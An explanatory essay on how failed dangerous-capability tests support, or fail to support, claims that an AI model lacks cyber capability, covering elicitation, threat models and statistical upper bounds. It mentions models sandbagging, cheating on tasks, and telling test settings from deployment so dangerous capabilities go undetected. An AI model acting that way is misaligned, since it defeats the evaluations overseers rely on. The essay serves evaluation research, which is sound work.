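# How doubts about test coverage and elicitation should widen claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

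## How tests are used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. These are abilities that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. When a model fails such tests, the developer often makes an absence claim, which is the conclusion that the model lacks the capability. The developer may rely on this claim to release the model with lighter safeguards than a more dangerous model would need.

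*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe, gradable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and hold back release or further training if it can. These steps only cover what to do when the model succeeds. When it fails, evaluators rely on an unstated assumption that if they cannot get the model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably doesn't have the dangerous capability. Any claim that the model lacks the capability depends on this assumption, which is made up of several smaller ones.

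### One cyber example, from feared harm to claim

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models released in July, contains a complete example of such an argument. OpenAI wanted to show that the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, falls short of "Critical" cyber capability. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks.

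The feared harm, severe damage from cyberattacks, is too broad to test for, so evaluators narrow it to threat scenarios, which describe how a given actor could cause harm with the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds each scenario from an actor, a method of attack and a target. In its example, a technical non-expert uses a model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. In OpenAI's more extreme scenario, someone gives the model a goal, and the model does everything else needed to attack hardened targets.

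First, the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This shortcut is sensible, but it works only for attacks that the evaluators know about, and governments keep some methods secret. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model acting on its own might find routes that no human has considered.

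The next part of the argument is the capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. When a threshold is a test score, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to measure how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model. Even then, volunteers in a study don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints.

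For its main proxy task, a test named VulnLMP, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including web browsers, and turn them into working exploits. This is unusually realistic, since many cyber tests consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. But to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, success at the proxy has to be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. An attacker who gets in with a stolen password needs no browser exploit, so a model's failure to write one is little evidence that it couldn't attack that way. VulnLMP is therefore stronger evidence on the first half of OpenAI's threshold than on the second. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could push evaluators towards tasks on which the model does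 badly.

Then the evaluators have to get the model's best performance out of it, by prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or more computation. This effort is elicitation. OpenAI ran Sol with large amounts of computation in campaigns that lasted several days, inside software that kept many lines of investigation going in parallel. Goemans and colleagues separate two ways for elicitation to fall short: the evaluators don't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Even diligent evaluators may lack something that an attacker has. A state might own a private collection of vulnerabilities to train the model on. Budgets matter too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Irregular, a security testing company, and reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators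 need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. (Tokens are the small units of text in which developers count a model's work.)

Sol produced no working full-chain exploit, so its strict score was zero. It did find credible memory-safety flaws, and in some cases it got as far as controlled exploitation primitives, the building blocks of an exploit. One of these came from a flaw that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had only turned into a crash. These partial results are arguably more informative than the score, because they give some idea of how far Sol was from succeeding.

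OpenAI concluded from this and its other evaluations that Sol is below Critical. It extended the conclusion to the two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, because they do worse than Sol on other cyber tests. The danger is that this wording claims more than the evidence supports. OpenAI had been more careful in a June announcement, saying that Sol had not produced a full-chain exploit "under the conditions tested" and that benchmark thresholds could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says more bluntly that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

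### Why one success counts for more than many failures

If a model breaks into a hardened browser once, that shows it can, even if the prompts were clumsy, the budget small or the choice of tasks odd. If it fails, inability is only one of several possible explanations. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Limitations* gives the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers, without changing the model, built a suitable scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps.

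OpenAI made both kinds of argument about its next model, Astra, within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, because the preliminary results were too strong to support a claim that Astra lacked it. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it could point to expert-led assessments in which Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

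The argument about Sol depends on every one of its steps being right, while the argument about Astra depends mostly on the exploits working. OpenAI also had to generalise from the systems it tried, because its threshold refers to many systems. Successes can be spurious too. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra also did well on that set, and used two zero-days in the process.

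*Safety Cases* (2024) says that an argument for the absence of a capability must establish that the model cannot do the proxy tasks even after being fine-tuned for them, and that the fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. Developers could then try to show a comfortable margin of safety. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) goes further and argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but cannot show that it has no more than that unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. On this account, anyone who argues for absence from behaviour alone is assuming that the model cooperates, even if they don't say so.

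OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. But the same document's "below Critical" claim is about an upper limit. Inferring an upper limit from a lower bound requires a further premise about how much more a well-equipped attacker could obtain, which test scores don't provide.

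A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks the capability. CeSIA is right that tests cannot conclusively prove absence, but almost no empirical claim can be conclusively proved. A model that fails after testers have tried long and in varied ways to elicit a capability is less likely to have it than a model that nobody has tested. How much less likely depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it would reveal the capability if the model had it.

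### What an error bar covers

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 60 cyber tasks with five attempts at each, and the model fails every attempt.

The model solved none of the 60 tasks, but its true success rate on tasks of this kind could be higher than zero, since the sample may by chance have included only tasks it fails. If it could solve one such task in ten, given five attempts at each, it would fail all 60 fewer than two times in a thousand, so the developer can reasonably dismiss that rate. A rate of one in a hundred, however, would produce 60 failures more than half the time, so the developer can't rule it out. The one-sided upper bound lies between these two rates. It is the highest success rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. At 95 percent confidence, it is the rate at which a result this poor would still occur 5 percent of the time. For 60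 tasks and no successes, the bound is just under 5 percent.

A confidence interval works on the same principle but has two ends. If evaluators repeated a test many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. It takes extra assumptions to say, as people often do, that one particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. For a claim that a capability is absent, only the upper end matters, because the concern is that the model is more capable than it looked.

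The "plus or minus" form can also give misleading ranges when a success rate is near 0% or 100%. The system card reports AISI's result for Sol on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks as 95.0% ± 9.8%, a range that extends to an impossible 104.8%. For the invented test, with 60 failures and no successes, the most common formula gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be zero. A test with no successes therefore needs an upper bound instead.

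This arithmetic accounts only for chance in which tasks the evaluators drew and how the attempts went. It assumes that the tasks of interest are of the same kind as the tested ones, and that the attacker has the same prompts, tools and budget as the evaluator. If the 60 tasks are all puzzles about web applications and the threat is a browser exploit, the 5 percent bound can be correct and still have no bearing on the threat. Similarly, if the model would solve 12 of the 60 tasks with ten times the tokens, adding hundreds of similar tasks at the original budget would not reveal this. It would only shrink the upper bound on the success rate at that budget, making the developer more confident about a rate that does not apply to an attacker who can use more tokens.

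*Position* (2025) traces many failures of AI evaluation to this habit of treating a score as a measurement of capability without defining what "capability" means for that benchmark. Without that definition, it is hard to tell what quantity an error bar describes. Even a very wide interval can leave out the main doubt. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the length of task that Sol can complete, but this interval depends on METR's choice to discard the attempts in which the model cheated.

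The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The experts give three main reasons. Many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure, good benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no one can anticipate every way a model might fail or every use people will find for it.

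Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A multiple-choice test can overstate the ability of a model that has learned shortcuts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness. Overstatement is the safer error when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Understatement is more worrying, and the report describes a trend that makes it more likely. Models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

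### Fewer and harder tasks

The problem is more pressing in late 2026 than it was a year earlier, because strong models now pass most of the tests in many suites. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that saturated suites can confirm that a model has reached some level, but are weaker at locating the upper end of what the best models can do. To claim that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator has to locate that upper end.

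Replacement tests also saturate quickly. OpenAI found most of its original capture-the-flag set fully saturated, so it assembled 63 challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved even with a lot of computation. Sol scored 96.7 percent on them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models performed well above that trend. A claim that one model lacks a capability is therefore little evidence about its successor, and OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical fewer than eight weeks after it published the system card for Sol.

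Only a small number of very hard tasks can still support claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, models must find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges that Irregular ran, but none of the nine in the top tier, "Elite". A model able to solve one Elite challenge in ten would fail all nine about 39 percent of the time.

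## What the claim "the model lacks capability X" asserts

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical test, whose model failed all 60 cyber tasks, announces that the model "lacks the capability to carry out a serious cyberattack". This could mean three things. On a narrow reading, the model failed these 60 tasks. On a middle reading, it would fail tasks of this kind in general. On a broad reading, no relevant actor could use it to cause serious harm. The developer has only seen the failures, but it needs the broad reading to be true to justify releasing the model with light safeguards.

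### From failed tasks to no harm

Even the narrow reading is true only if the grading was right. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Completeness matters more for an absence claim, because an incomplete test can mark a working attack as a failure. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin mention a harmless case in which GPT-4 seemed to have got worse at a coding task after an update, but only because the grader couldn't handle the new format of its code.

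The middle reading also requires the 60 tasks to be a fair sample of their kind, and someone has to say what that kind is, such as puzzles about web applications or anything that involves exploiting software. A fair sample is enough if "would fail" means "would fail with the same prompts, tools and budget". If it means "would fail whatever anyone tried", the developer also has to assume that nobody could elicit much more than it did. Goemans and colleagues use the term "substitution" for replacing a claim about the model's skill with a claim about its score on a set of tasks. In their template, the evaluator states separately that the tasks and test conditions represent real ones.

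The broad reading adds premises about the world outside the test. The evaluators must have thought of the scenarios that matter, an attacker must need the skills they tested, and the attacker must not have better means of elicitation than the evaluators had. A person working with the model must also be unable to do what the model can't do alone. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) shows formally that if a group can't guarantee an outcome, no part of the group can, but a group can sometimes guarantee what none of its members could guarantee alone. So "the model can't" does not imply "the model and its user can't". Inability in Wang's sense is also weaker than safety requires, since it only means that the group has no course of action that works whatever everyone else does. An attacker who succeeds one time in five can be "unable" by this definition and still be dangerous.

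The broad reading can also be true when the narrow one is false. A model could solve half of the 60 tasks and still be useless to attackers if real attacks are much harder, or if the attackers could do as well without it. Goemans and colleagues allow for this by making a comparative claim about whether the model lets an attacker, such as a technical non-expert, do the tasks as well as someone from a more skilled tier.

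They also separate conventional attacks, for which evaluators can list scenarios, from novel ones that resemble no known attack. For novel attacks, their template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the argument if monitoring finds something. So part of their case that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk doesn't come from capability tests.

### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

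The middle and broad readings are about what the model could do, not just what it did. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may do poorly on a test in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. He could also do well without the ability, for instance if he had seen these particular vases before.

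In the full definition, the evaluator first chooses the tasks and defines success. The model then has the capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across those tasks whenever it tries. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of sampling the model's output and the scaffold.

A model "tries" to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. This definition assumes nothing about the model's mind. An evaluator can check whether a model is trying to add by varying the question "What is 23 + 34?". If it is, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that passes this check but gets the sum wrong has tried to add and failed.

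On this account, a failure counts against a capability only if the model was trying, so Harding and Sharadin's protocol excludes refusals and other non-attempts. They think safety training mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful things, and leaves it about as likely to succeed when it does try. If the model in the hypothetical test had refused 20 of the 60 tasks, the evaluator would have only 40 real failures, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from just under 5 percent to about 7 percent. Even that bound would be too low, because the model would probably have refused the tasks that looked most like real attacks.

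The definition is also why a success counts for more than a failure. An evaluator can show a capability by finding one set of conditions under which the model succeeds, but must rule out every set to show its absence.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately gets things wrong, is hard for this account to handle. A sandbagging model isn't trying, so its failures shouldn't count as evidence that it lacks the capability. But it could pass the arithmetic check by imitating a weaker model, because its wrong answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle what best explains an output, and say that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

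They also discuss a possible counterexample, a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that this model can't produce hate speech, yet perhaps it would succeed if it tried. Whether it counts as lacking the capability depends on who has access to it. Someone who can only send prompts would get no hate speech, but someone who can retrain the model might undo the safety training.

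### What a precise claim has to fix

Since no evaluator can rule out every set of conditions, a defensible claim has to limit the conditions it covers. Harding and Sharadin do this for what they call deployment-specific abilities. If people use a model only through a web page, for example, they control just the prompt, so the evaluator can hold everything else fixed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should specify about the system: its version, how the evaluator accessed it, its settings, its tools and its inference budget (how much computation it may use on a task). A claim that the model lacks a capability needs all of this, plus a description of the people who might misuse the model.

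The claim has to name the actor and the actor's skill, because ruling out help to a beginner is much easier than ruling out help to an intelligence service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether their elicitation matches what attackers would do. It gave 75 percent to one framework that mentioned scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting but didn't explain which attackers would use which.

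Anyone making the claim also has to specify which tools come with the model. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, memory and tools. The difference matters because a scaffold changes the information the model receives and the actions it can take (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, 2026). Their argument is about how models tend to behave, but access to tools also affects what a model can do.

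Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune it as they like. The developer also can't withdraw a model that people have already copied, so Goemans and colleagues want the safety case for an open-weight model to cover a longer period.

Budget and number of attempts are separate parameters. One attempt of a million tokens uses as many tokens as a thousand attempts of a thousand tokens each, but a hard exploit may need the single long attempt, while a task solvable by a lucky guess may need the thousand short ones. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a system's capability as the targets it can reach within stated amounts of work, which makes the budget part of the definition.

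The claim also depends on what success rate counts as having the capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives an example of an acceptable threshold: 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task. To show this, an evaluator would need about 4,600 attempts at each task, all of them failures. A suite of 60 tasks would need about 276,000 attempts, compared with 300 in the hypothetical test.

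Finally, the claim needs a period of validity, because other people will write better scaffolds for the model after release, even if its weights stay the same. The reviewers of the DeepMind case wanted developers to state in advance what observation would invalidate a safety case.

Researchers often leave out much more basic information. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4 percent of the full-text papers it audited gave the date of the evaluation. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether reasoning was on.

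For the hypothetical test, a precise claim might be that a criminal group with ordinary programming skills would break into a hardened server less than 1 percent of the time if it used the model through the developer's own servers with standard security tools, spent up to $1,000 on a target and made up to 100 attempts. The developer might add that the claim expires after six months, or sooner if someone publishes a much better scaffold. The 60 failures don't establish the claim, but its wording shows what further evidence the developer would need.

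### The assumptions that evaluators should declare

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and justify them to outside experts. The three assumptions they list for existing models all concern representativeness, meaning whether the test adequately stands in for what could happen outside it.

Comprehensive threat modelling means that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify claiming this for misuse if evaluators can find every route that malicious people would find, though this is hard when those people work for a state.

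Proxy task validity means that a model must be able to succeed at the proxy to succeed at the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify this claim for misuse too, if evaluators understand the attack as well as the attackers do, but they don't see how to justify it for a model acting on its own.

Adequate elicitation depends even more on the threat. If the threat is human misuse, evaluators can give themselves an unfair advantage over attackers by fine-tuning a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the threat is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify the claim that they have done so.

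Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for developers who want to make claims about future models. These developers test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's view of how far developers can justify each assumption. It also adds whether the assumption concerns representativeness.

| Assumption about future models | Can developers justify it? | Does it concern representativeness? |
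| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators have considered all routes to harm open to the next models | Perhaps for misuse, but not yet; not for models acting on their own | Yes, of the scenarios |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities well | Same difficulties as for existing models | Yes, of the tasks |
| Dangerous capabilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present | Yes, since the precursor stands in for the danger |
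| Evaluators elicit the precursors adequately | Same difficulties as for existing models | Yes, of the test conditions |
| The gap in training computation between precursor and danger is large enough to catch the precursor first | Not robustly | No, it concerns timing |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability, including data, architecture and algorithms | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly | No |
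| Forecasts based on the evaluations are accurate | Only with a track record, which did not exist in 2024 | No |

Barnett and Thiergart say that if developers can't justify the assumptions, regulators should halt development and nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests, which leaves only the narrow reading. This rule about inference seems too strict. A developer that is fairly confident its scenarios cover most of the risk knows more than the results of its 60 tests. It can't claim outright that the capability is absent, but it could make a weaker claim, with a higher upper bound.

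### Capability as an upper bound on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will get on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Redwood calls that number the capability, so the definition starts from the risk instead of the model's abilities. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden ways into a system) a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it and then extrapolates from the proxy task to the measure.

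To complete a capability evaluation in this sense, the evaluator therefore still has to extrapolate from zero successes out of 60 to an amount of harm. The upper bound of just under 5 percent does not remove this step, because it limits only the success rate. The extrapolation requires most of the premises of the broad reading.

Redwood also treats elicitation as a way to set bounds. A developer can bound what human attackers could do with a model by hiring a red team to play the attackers. The bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, but would not be more competent than everyone in the open-source community. Redwood distinguishes this from elicitation that bounds what the model might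 do when something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour.

These bounds apply to deployments in which the model and its environment stay fixed. As scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer has to repeat the evaluation, and repeating it helps only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

Under Redwood's definition, the same model can have a low capability in one deployment and a high one in another. That makes the definition more useful than Harding and Sharadin's for deciding whether to release a model in a particular way. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers what the model could do under other conditions, so it is more useful for thinking about what would happen if the weights leaked.

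### Cases in which the readings come apart

Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in 1,000 tries, and an attacker can easily check each try on a private copy of the target. If the tries are independent, 1,000 give a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and 3,000 give about 95 percent. The middle reading looks true because the model nearly always fails, but the broad reading is false for anyone who can make a few thousand tries. The hypothetical test would probably miss the problem, since a model with this success rate on every task would fail all 300 attempts about 74 percent of the time. A rate just below the 0.1 percent threshold in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* would be acceptable under it, yet would give an attacker almost the same odds.

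Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so this model seems to lack the capability. But they add that the necessary degree of reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single success may be a concern. An evaluator could also treat "generate several thousand exploits and keep one that works" as background conditions, under which the model succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks its output at random and could in principle produce any text, including a working exploit. That program isn't dangerous, because it would need far more tries than anyone could make. It also matters that exploits are easy to check. If every failed try risked alerting the target, success once in 1,000 would be much less useful to an attacker.

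When a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned version as a new model, so strictly speaking the original may still lack the capability. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they regard its success as indirect evidence that the original already had the capability. For the broad reading, it hardly matters which of the two models has it. The claim fails if attackers can download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves. If they have only monitored access and can't fine-tune, the claim may hold until someone steals the weights. What the fine-tuning required also matters, because an attacker who had to write thousands of expert examples supplied much of the expertise.

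Now suppose the model fails alone and with a beginner, but an experienced security tester succeeds with its help. A claim about beginners would still hold, but a claim about experts would not, unless the expert could have succeeded without the model. To check this, the evaluator needs a comparison group of experts working unaided. Harding and Sharadin leave the abilities of users to another paper. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on proxy tasks doesn't always predict real outcomes, especially when people and AI work together. A fully automated test like the hypothetical one is therefore weak evidence about what an expert could do with the model.

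The last case is a model that succeeds only at 100 times the tested budget. By the definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, the model lacks the capability at the tested budget and has it at the higher one. By Harding and Sharadin's general definition, it has the capability because some set of conditions works, even if nobody could pay for those conditions. On the broad reading, whether it has the capability depends on what the attacker can pay. If each attempt in the hypothetical test cost $10, the developer spent $3,000, and repeating the whole test at 100 times the budget would cost $300,000. But an attacker who cares about one target could make a single attempt at the higher budget for $1,000.

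## What statistics can say about tasks of the kind that was tested

The developer in the hypothetical test might settle for a version of the middle reading with the prompts, tools and budget fixed, and claim only that the model would rarely solve other tasks like the 60 it failed. Statistics can put a number on "rarely", but that number depends heavily on what the developer counts as one observation.

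### The upper bound after no successes

Let p be the probability that the model solves a task picked at random from the kind in question. It fails one such task with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 tasks it is 4.9 percent, the "just under 5 percent" quoted earlier.

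The bound is roughly 3/n, or 5 percent for 60 tasks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends it as a guard against assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has yet come to harm. The rule is too cautious when n is small. For 12 failures, it gives 25 percent instead of the exact 22 percent.

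Some published formulas give higher figures because they start from a two-sided interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an interval that puts half of the permitted error at each end. At 95 percent confidence, its formula would give an upper bound of 6.0 percent for 60 failures in 60 attempts. A developer that cares only about the upper bound can use the lower, one-sided figure, as long as it chose the one-sided method before seeing the results.

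An evaluator can also use the equation to plan a test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) rearranges it to give how many failures in a row would support a success rate below a chosen limit. The number is 299 for a limit of 1 percent and 598 for 0.5 percent. Even a model below the limit can be unlikely to pass. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, would get through 299 tasks without a success only about 22 percent of the time.

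### Why the ordinary error bar vanishes

The usual error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed success rate. Evaluators usually estimate the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), using the observed rate p̂ in place of the unknown true rate. When the model fails every task, p̂ is zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero and the error bar for the hypothetical test comes out as 0% ± 0%.

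Suppose a model's true success rate is 3 percent. The correct standard error for 60 tasks is then about 2.2 percentage points. But the model has a 16 percent chance of failing all 60 tasks, and the evaluator would then calculate a standard error of zero. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, would also give zero, because any resample of 60 failures is another 60 failures.

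Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in their *Position* paper on small benchmarks, found that the usual formula is inaccurate even when the scores aren't all zero. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for 60 failures in 60 attempts runs from zero to 6.0 percent, or a Bayesian one.

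A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about p before the test. If the prior is flat, meaning that every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, 60 failures leave a 95 percent probability that p is below 4.8 percent. This is almost the same number as before, but it is a probability about this particular model. The result depends on the prior. After 60 failures, the expected success rate is 1.6 percent with the flat prior and 0.8 percent with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an evaluator who claims no prior knowledge.

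Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about this kind of conflict. They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later decisions. For instance, a developer that ranked two models by their upper bounds might put the stronger safeguards on whichever model it had tested less. They write that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and they want the prior to include everything the analyst knows. This is good advice for a developer's internal decisions, but it is harder to accept in a public claim because the developer has a commercial interest in a low prior.

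### 300 attempts, 60 tasks or 12 families

The formula needs a value of n, and the hypothetical test offers at least three.

| What counts as one observation | n | 95% upper bound | What the figure bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 300 | 1.0% | The average chance that a single attempt succeeds on these same 60 tasks |
| One task, with five attempts | 60 | 4.9% | The share of tasks of this kind that the model would solve at least once in five attempts |
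| One family of five related tasks | 12 | 22% | The share of families of this kind that the model could solve, if it solves all of a family or none |

The 1.0 percent figure is legitimate if it is applied only to the 60 tasks tested. Each attempt at these tasks is a fresh draw of the model's output, and the bound on the average success rate holds even if some tasks are much easier than others. But the success rate on a single task could be much higher than the average. A model that succeeds at a task 45 percent of the time would still fail all five attempts about 5 percent of the time.

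The attempts also have to be separate. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, repeatedly sent identical requests to language models, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeats were exact copies because an intermediate server had stored the earlier answers. An evaluator with this problem could count 300 attempts when only 60 were separate.

The figure is wrong when the developer applies it to new tasks. Suppose the model always solves 3 percent of all tasks of this kind and never solves the rest. There is a 16 percent chance that a sample of 60 tasks contains none it can solve, in which case it fails them all. Four more attempts at each task don't change that probability, since the model always fails the tasks it can't solve. Someone who treated the 300 attempts as independent would calculate a probability of about one in 10,000 and wrongly rule out the 3 percent rate.

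Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, wrote an early guide to this problem for AI evaluators, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The uncertainty in a score then comes partly from which questions were drawn and partly from the model's inconsistency on each question. More attempts at each question reduce only the uncertainty from inconsistency. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and unlimited attempts could never cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, five attempts cut it by 53 percent, so after that, money is better spent on new tasks.

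But new tasks help much less if they resemble the old ones. The developer might have written its 60 tasks as 12 families of five, each built around one kind of flaw, so that a model able to exploit the flaw solves all five and any other model solves none. The test then has only 12 independent results, and the bound rises to 22 percent. Miller measured the effect of such clustering on evaluations of Anthropic's models. Allowing for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which consists of the same maths problems in several languages, but raised it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. DROP and RACE-H have the same basic design, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without measuring it.

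Results within most families will fall between perfect agreement and independence. A common approximation divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five tasks to a family and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 tasks count as about 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14 percent.

Sixty failures provide no information about ρ. Miller's correction for clustering uses differences between scores, so when every score is zero it gives a standard error of zero, just like the ordinary formula. The developer could instead run the same tasks on a stronger model, or give its own model hints, and see whether the successes cluster. This evidence would be indirect, because tasks that succeed or fail together for one model might not for another, but it would be better than assuming independence. In simulations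 of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian analysis that modelled the clusters gave correct intervals at every sample size.

### How much a run of failures should change a belief

A bound of 4.9 percent doesn't measure how much the developer has learned from the test. To measure this, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one with an elevated rate of harm and one with half that rate. Dividing the probability of the test result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other gives the factor by which the result should change the odds between them.

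By this method, 60 independent failures are strong evidence against frequent success but almost no evidence about rare success. They cut the odds that the model succeeds 10 percent of the time rather than 5 percent by a factor of about 26. The odds of 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent fall by only about a quarter, and the odds of 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent fall by 3 percent. Kaur, who works for a security company's research lab, calculates that even 100,000 independent trials without a success couldn't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

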